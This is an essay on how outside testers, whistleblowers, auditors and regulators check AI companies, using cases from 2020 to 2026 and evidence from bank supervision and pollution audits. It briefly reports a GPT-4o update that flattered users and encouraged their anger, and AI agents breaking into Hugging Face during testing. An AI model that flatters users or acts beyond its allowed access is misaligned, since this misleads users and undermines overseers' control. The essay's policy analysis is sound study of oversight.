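In April 2025 OpenAI overruled some of its own testers. Staff who tried a planned update to GPT-4o thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, so the testers had only their impressions to support their concern. The company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when the measurements look good.

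Testers who run out of time are in a similar position. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple software around it, and that more work would probably reveal greater abilities. The *Financial Times* reported that month that some testers had less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

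OpenAI has also released models while outside testers still had open questions. It launched GPT-5.5 although the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards, and GPT-5.6 although the institute expected to find more jailbreaks. A developer that waited until skilled attackers found nothing might never release a model, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In both cases OpenAI made that decision, and it stood to earn money from the release.

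### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Critics who work for a developer can lose their jobs. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for that investigation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody explained what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told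 him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It did not say what the researchers had done, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

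Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule during a legitimate conversation about safety. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Without seeing the material, outsiders cannot tell whether he removed enough. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could compare the material with the company's policy and publish only a conclusion.

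Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower project than METR had proposed. It is harder to find out whether other employees have become more cautious. The three wrote that their former colleagues were afraid, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Such fear would matter even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because the remaining staff do not know exactly which conduct to avoid.

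Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. After the news site Vox published the terms, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

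The law gives critics limited protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But it covers only employees who work on those risks, and only when they report to public authorities or to responsible people within the company. That provision does not cover an employee who takes the same concern to METR. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, went to a House committee in May 2025, but the committee had not begun to amend it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

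### Google's break with its ethics team

In a comparable dispute in 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on reducing those risks. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her.

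In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had used a program to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Here too, the employer cited the handling of information, and the researcher's supporters saw the dismissal as retaliation.

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), came out a few weeks later and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. The dispute probably brought it more readers, but Google lost the two people best placed to press the criticism on the engineers building the company's models.

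### Safe harbours for independent testers

Outside researchers can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid trying to get around safeguards, which is what red teams do. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour), provided that the researchers follow rules on matters such as privacy and the disclosure of flaws. The technical promise is harder to keep because a tester and a criminal may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that developers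 could explain suspensions and allow appeals. A developer's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies that might sue.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who finds one may report it to only one company or post it online. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw. It also proposes that developers accept reports of any kind of flaw, including those outside conventional computer security, and that a coordinating body pass each report to every company affected. That body would need excellent security, because a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be valuable to attackers.

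Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing private data and following the company's disclosure policy. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt. In October 2024, however, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI red-teaming from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress agreed.

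Evaluators may also have to testify to regulators. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article hostile to the big laboratories' safety campaign, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission plans to compel testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator has good reason to want what METR knows about the agents' break-ins, but companies may show evaluators less if they expect a government lawyer to read it later.

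### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Many of these protections depend on voluntary promises, and companies have a mixed record of keeping them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, which included internal and external red-teaming and making it easier for outsiders to report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. A company that did the work without publishing anything would have scored badly, but outsiders have only public evidence to judge whether a company has kept its promises.

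*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are documents explaining how a developer will recognise and handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so part of the gap would be fairly easy to close. The paper also found that companies generally failed to specify which abilities in a model would make them pause development. A critic may therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability and still be unable to show that the company has broken a promise.

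### Duties to test and duties to act

Some of these frameworks now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets penalties for not following it. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers' frameworks must cover outside evaluation and deployment decisions, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. The rules differ in what they require after a bad result.

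| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside testing | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Required, with exceptions | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company must disclose how far it uses outside evaluators | The company must follow its own framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
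| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; not yet fully in operation | Optional, but the laws regulate who may do it | The audit report must include remedies for the faults found |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The framework must address it | The company must report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Independent audits of compliance | Incident reporting similar to California's |
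| White House accord | Voluntary | The company hires an auditor by 31 December | A board committee should make sure that the company fixes the problems |

The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to hold back a dangerous model, but each company decides what counts as too dangerous. A company may also skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which gave the European Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

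In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026. They removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

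California's two newer laws concern the quality of auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not have a financial or business interest likely to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. From 2029 they must register with the state before carrying out audits covered by the laws. Developers don't have to commission an audit, but if they do, they could use it as evidence in their favour when sued over harm caused by their models. This gives companies a reason to hire auditors but also to prefer lenient ones, which is why the rules on independence matter. The state's governor has asked experts whether auditors should work inside the laboratories.

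### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but it has no legal force. It sets no standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

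AI Central complains that the signatories already had all four layers and had publicly demanded stricter rules for themselves that same month. It also criticises the lack of deadlines, which the White House has since partly remedied. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that date too. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The committee could therefore meet on time without an auditor's report.

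The committee could still be useful because directors can overrule managers who want to release a model. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do when it hears of a serious problem.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology studied bias in Facebook's advertising from outside the company and later worked on responsible AI at its parent, Meta. She argues that outside testers need other tools to back them up if they are to change what companies do, and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Several bills in Congress would provide such a tool by giving the government power over releases. The table draws partly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,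 2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Bill | Who would test | What could follow a bad result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could refuse the approval needed for release | Introduced in the Senate |
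| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised by one of its two original sponsors |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release | Introduced in the House; in committee |

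Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The American AI Security Act gives the agency 30 days to review a model, which can be extended by another 30. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model. Officials therefore can't block a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous one through.

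Government control has its own risks. Bogen and co-authors warn that regulation can protect established companies from competitors, and that industry proposals for testing focus on catastrophe and may overlook civil rights. A government could also block or approve a model for political reasons.

Democrats will control Congress from January and some Republicans share their concerns about AI, but Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, before then. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced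 the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. As introduced, it might not have applied to that break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model, because it covers only systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing.

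## What have other fields learned from bringing in critics?

The bills before Congress rest on the assumption that companies behave better when outsiders can inspect and stop their work. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. Studies of critics in AI rarely have a comparison group, such as similar models that no outsider examined. Some researchers in other fields have made better comparisons, either by assigning critics at random or by studying chance events that removed critics from some organisations but not others.

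### Does a critic have to be sincere?

A hired red-teamer, like the Vatican's Devil's Advocate, attacks because it is their job, whatever they privately believe. In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, on whether an appointed opponent improves decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. They also describe a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began.

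Devil's advocacy may not deliver all the benefits of sincere dissent. It appeals to organisations because it promises those benefits without the quarrels, as Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) observes. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Listeners knew that one advocate held the assigned view and that another held the opposite view, but did not know what the third believed. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people produced, the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates.

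The result for the first advocate is the most surprising, because that person believed the argument they made, just as the sincere dissenter did. Experiments of this kind give the dissenter the same prepared arguments in every condition, so better arguments cannot explain the difference. In an earlier experiment, people who listened to a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original opinion. Perhaps people find it easier to set aside an objection they expect, and hearing it makes them feel they have already considered the other side.

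Whether critics are sincere hardly matters when they attack a model, since a jailbreak works whatever the tester thinks of the company. Their sincerity may matter a good deal when people meet to decide what to do about the jailbreak. A developer who wants someone to argue against a launch would probably do better to invite a person who opposes it than to assign the role to a colleague who doesn't. The evidence is indirect, because people in a laboratory discussion have no launch date or shares at stake, and the researchers measured the quality of ideas rather than later harm.

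De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, found that teams with more dissent were more innovative only when their members took a real part in the team's decisions. They studied existing teams and did not assign dissenters at random, so something else about those teams may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds for AI developers, an evaluator who can read everything but has no part in release decisions may change less than that access would suggest.

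### Rewards for finding software flaws

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties paid to people who reported security flaws in two web browsers.

| | Google's Chrome | Mozilla's Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
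| Size of reward | Usually small, occasionally large | Fixed |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Each programme cost roughly $190,000 a year, which might have paid for one or two full-time security researchers. One or two employees would probably not have found a quarter of the flaws the company patched. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with hiring. The trade publication SecurityWeek put their advantage at between two and hundreds of times, a range so wide that the figure must depend heavily on the assumptions. Most people who received a reward received only one, which suggests that the companies would have struggled to pick the useful finders in advance.

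The browser study had no comparison group, so staff might have found some of the rewarded flaws anyway. Sridhar and Ng (2021) tried to deal with this kind of problem in a large dataset from HackerOne's reward programmes. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of one factor from others that tend to change with it. Their results also supported the claim that rewards are a cost-effective way for companies to improve security, but Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

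Rewards work well for browsers partly because the company and the finder agree on what counts as a flaw. If a web page can take over a visitor's computer, nobody disputes that something is wrong, and the company can repair the code and check the repair. The same is true of the ordinary software around an AI model. But jailbreaks are harder to fix for good, and a developer and a critic may not agree that a flattering or politically slanted answer deserves a reward.

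### Social scientists at the laboratory bench

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) puts an outsider next to engineers while they are still making choices, whereas a reward programme starts with a product that already exists. Erik Fisher developed the method as a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory, and the project later placed social scientists in more than 30 university and company laboratories in a dozen countries. Fisher and Guston (2012) explain in *STIR* that governments increasingly want laboratories to consider the social side of their work in ways that could affect the science and engineering themselves.

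Each visitor stays for about 12 weeks and regularly asks the researchers what prompted a decision they are facing, what they are taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow. Fisher calls this "midstream modulation" because it takes place after the decision to fund the research but before there is a product to regulate.

CSPO, the centre at Arizona State University that ran the project, says the researchers typically learned how much they influenced a technology's development. Some engineers also reconsidered their materials or safety procedures. But the evidence comes mainly from case studies by the visitors, who had reason to notice their own influence. Twelve weeks is also too short to find out whether a new habit lasts or whether the eventual product harms fewer people.

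The questions would be easy to ask at an AI company. Someone could sit with the team that designs the rewards for a model's training and ask, while the design can still change, what else those rewards might encourage. The answers may have less effect than in a small laboratory, though. A doctoral student can often switch to a safer material on their own authority, while an engineer working on one part of a large training run may need several managers to agree. A developer may also release another model before the visitor's 12 weeks are over.

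### When the bank supervisors left

Unlike the visitors in STIR, bank supervisors have power over the institutions they examine. Their effect is normally hard to measure because they pay most attention to the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison could make supervision look as if it caused risk. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying an office move.

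In the early 1980s, regional offices supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent money for homes. In September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had a better airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who moved were field supervisors, and they had almost 500 thrifts to supervise between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts was considered a heavy enough load for one supervisor. The shortage lasted about two years.

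The rules for federally chartered thrifts were the same everywhere, and the move was unrelated to how risky the local thrifts were. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare the change in these thrifts' behaviour with the change at thrifts elsewhere. The figures below come from an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), and the published ones may differ slightly.

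| Measure | Estimated effect of losing the supervisors |
|---|---|
| Risky property loans and investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 at the peak |
| Growth in total assets | 15 to 21% faster |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | Down about 1 percentage point |
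| Odds of failure | Up 30% |

Capital absorbs a bank's losses. The thrifts' reported capital ratio rose slightly while their real ratio fell, because they made more use of items such as goodwill that counted as capital on paper. Anyone who relied on the reported ratio would have thought the thrifts had become safer.

The rise in risky lending stopped in early 1986, when 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions arrived for six weeks of intensive inspections, which makes it more likely that supervision was the cause. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) also tested other explanations. Falling oil prices hurt Texas in particular, but thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same five states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such increase. Kandrac and Schlusche found much the same effect when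 they matched 167 of the affected thrifts with 167 similar ones elsewhere.

The estimate for failures is less direct. The researchers worked out how strongly risky lending and weak capital predicted failure in other regions, then applied that relationship to the extra risk in this one. By this estimate, the chance of failure rose from about 26 to 31 per cent, which meant roughly 24 more failures and a $5.4 billion loss to the government's insurance fund.

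This is some of the best evidence that the presence of inspectors changes what companies do, even when the rules stay the same. It suggests that a developer's published safety framework may achieve little if nobody checks how the company follows it. But thrift supervisors could also insist that a thrift's board make corrections, and officials in Washington could issue binding orders if the board refused. A separate group, the examiners, checked the books for violations but could not demand anything. Both kinds of oversight declined after the move, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from gathering information and how much from the power to act on it. METR can judge Anthropic's decisions as a supervisor would, but like the examiners, it cannot demand changes.

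Risk was also easier to measure at thrifts than it is in AI. Everyone agreed which loans were risky, and every thrift reported them on the same form, whereas no standard form exists for reporting how dangerous an AI model is. A thrift's loans change gradually, so someone who visits a few times a year can keep up, but an AI developer can change a model's behaviour in weeks.

### Being on site, and getting too close

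*Bank Supervision*, a review by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), also concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, although researchers disagree more about whether it has downsides. Examiners' physical presence may matter too. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* found that when the Covid pandemic forced examiners to work remotely, banks far from their supervisor's office shifted towards riskier assets and became less cautious about future losses. Shin's explanation is that on-site examiners pick up "soft" information that does not appear in documents. This supports giving AI evaluators desks at the company and chances to talk informally with staff, as well as access to files, and it counts against rules that make them ask the company before they talk to an employee.

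Examiners who spend years at one bank may start to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff deferred too much to the banks. He relied on interviews, so he could not measure how much risk this deference had allowed.

A study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, which Kandrac and Schlusche describe, had a stronger design. State and federal regulators take turns inspecting some American banks on a fixed schedule, and the banks tended to put off corrections until the stricter of the two arrived. The study shows that an inspector's leniency matters, but that leniency may not have come from familiarity. For AI, the finding supports giving another evaluator the same access METR has at Anthropic, or changing evaluators periodically.

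### Changing who pays the auditor

Inspectors may also be lenient because they need the work. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to undergo an outside audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different audit system.

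Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

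The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid each auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Rechecking:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

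| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that really were just below it | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit (last two rows). Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. These auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial.

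Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when the bonuses began at the start of the second year. The other parts probably depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could look for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody rechecked their work, a plant could bribe its auditor.

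### Did the air and water get cleaner?

Plants in the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affected the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

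The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because an honest report was likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was less than 50 per cent over.

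Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. The experiment persuaded Gujarat's regulator to adopt the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the new guidelines to the experiment.

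### Could AI auditors work this way?

The Gujarat experiment reached the last of the five steps from a reported flaw to less harm, or came close, since pollution is known to damage health. No study of critics in AI has got that far. The experiment also raises doubts about the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, with someone else deciding how to spend it. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing roughly the same work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where getting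 to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators and companies more time to grow close.

Rechecking would also need a different design for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. If an auditor falsified one reading at each, and each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one false reading would be rechecked is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.8<sup>15</sup>). An AI evaluator might publish only two large reports a year. With the same 20 per cent chance for each report, a dishonest evaluator would escape any recheck almost two times in three. A second team would therefore have to recheck most reports, or at least the main findings of each.

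AI is easier to recheck than a factory in one respect, because a checkpoint doesn't change between tests the way a chimney's emissions can. Two evaluators can therefore test the identical model, but they would still need to agree on what to measure. The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and compared the results with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates. Two AI evaluators might use different attacks and different judges, and neither would have a legal limit to compare the results with.

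More inspections alone may not achieve much. In a companion experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most, visiting some ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. Their paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, estimates that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

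Inspectors' judgement about where to look therefore mattered a great deal. People who evaluate AI models have less freedom to use their own judgement, as METR's narrowed project at OpenAI shows.

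## Should critics join AI companies, work from outside or refuse to take part?

An evaluator who dislikes the terms a company offers can accept them, press for better ones from outside or have nothing more to do with the company. Employees with doubts about their employer have a similar choice, and several made theirs publicly in autumn 2026.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). In early October David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports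 for 12 launches of advanced models. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked employees who prioritize safety to leave. He grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and says he is not judging those who stay. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

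Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. He therefore has an interest in whether safety researchers take his advice, but taking it would not require them to give up research.

### The case for staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that he agreed with much of what Coxon had said. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not on track to find one. He thought the risk from present models was low, and he stayed at Anthropic.

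People who stay despite such views often reason that someone less careful would replace them. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, applied the argument to the whole company. He said that rivals who do not believe in the risks would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

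Critics also have more positive reasons to join. Only a developer can try a safety measure on its most advanced model before release, and staff hear about a plan while managers can still change it. A company that finds signs of danger in its own systems can show legislators that evidence, and its rivals may copy a precaution that turns out to be cheap.

The writer Scott Alexander has argued against telling worried staff to quit. He wants a worldwide pause in AI development but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks, survival will depend largely on how well the companies align their models, and they will do this worse if the people who care most have left. Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects much of the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a pause may well fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point.

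### The case for working outside

Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous abilities, which gave him more influence inside the company than most critics could hope for. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that its speed made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He complained that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, whereas nuclear power and aviation plan for failure in advance. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

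Benton left because he thinks politicians will not restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He was joining METR, which now has desks inside Anthropic. So working outside gives him a different employer, but he may still see many of the same documents.

Others rely on publicity. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that modest efforts to hold companies to account have achieved a remarkable amount, partly because many employees want to do the right thing and partly because managers fear losing them. One of his examples is a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt a dangerous training run only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. States would also lose much of their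 power to regulate AI safety.

After fierce criticism online, Dario Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the section on state laws. According to Wiblin, the changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model. The critics had so far won a concession on a lesser point, but not on the one Wiblin considers most important.

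Critics of AI's social effects often distrust any arrangement that depends on AI companies. Meredith Whittaker helped organise protests by Google's staff in 2018, left the following year and is now president of the messaging service Signal. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that modern AI needs data and computing power that only a few companies have. She adds that researchers who depend on those companies for resources or money have reason to avoid questions that threaten the companies, even if nobody tells them to. She compares this with the American military's influence on science during the Cold War. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, raise the same worry about universities that need companies' permission to study the most advanced models.

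### The case for refusing

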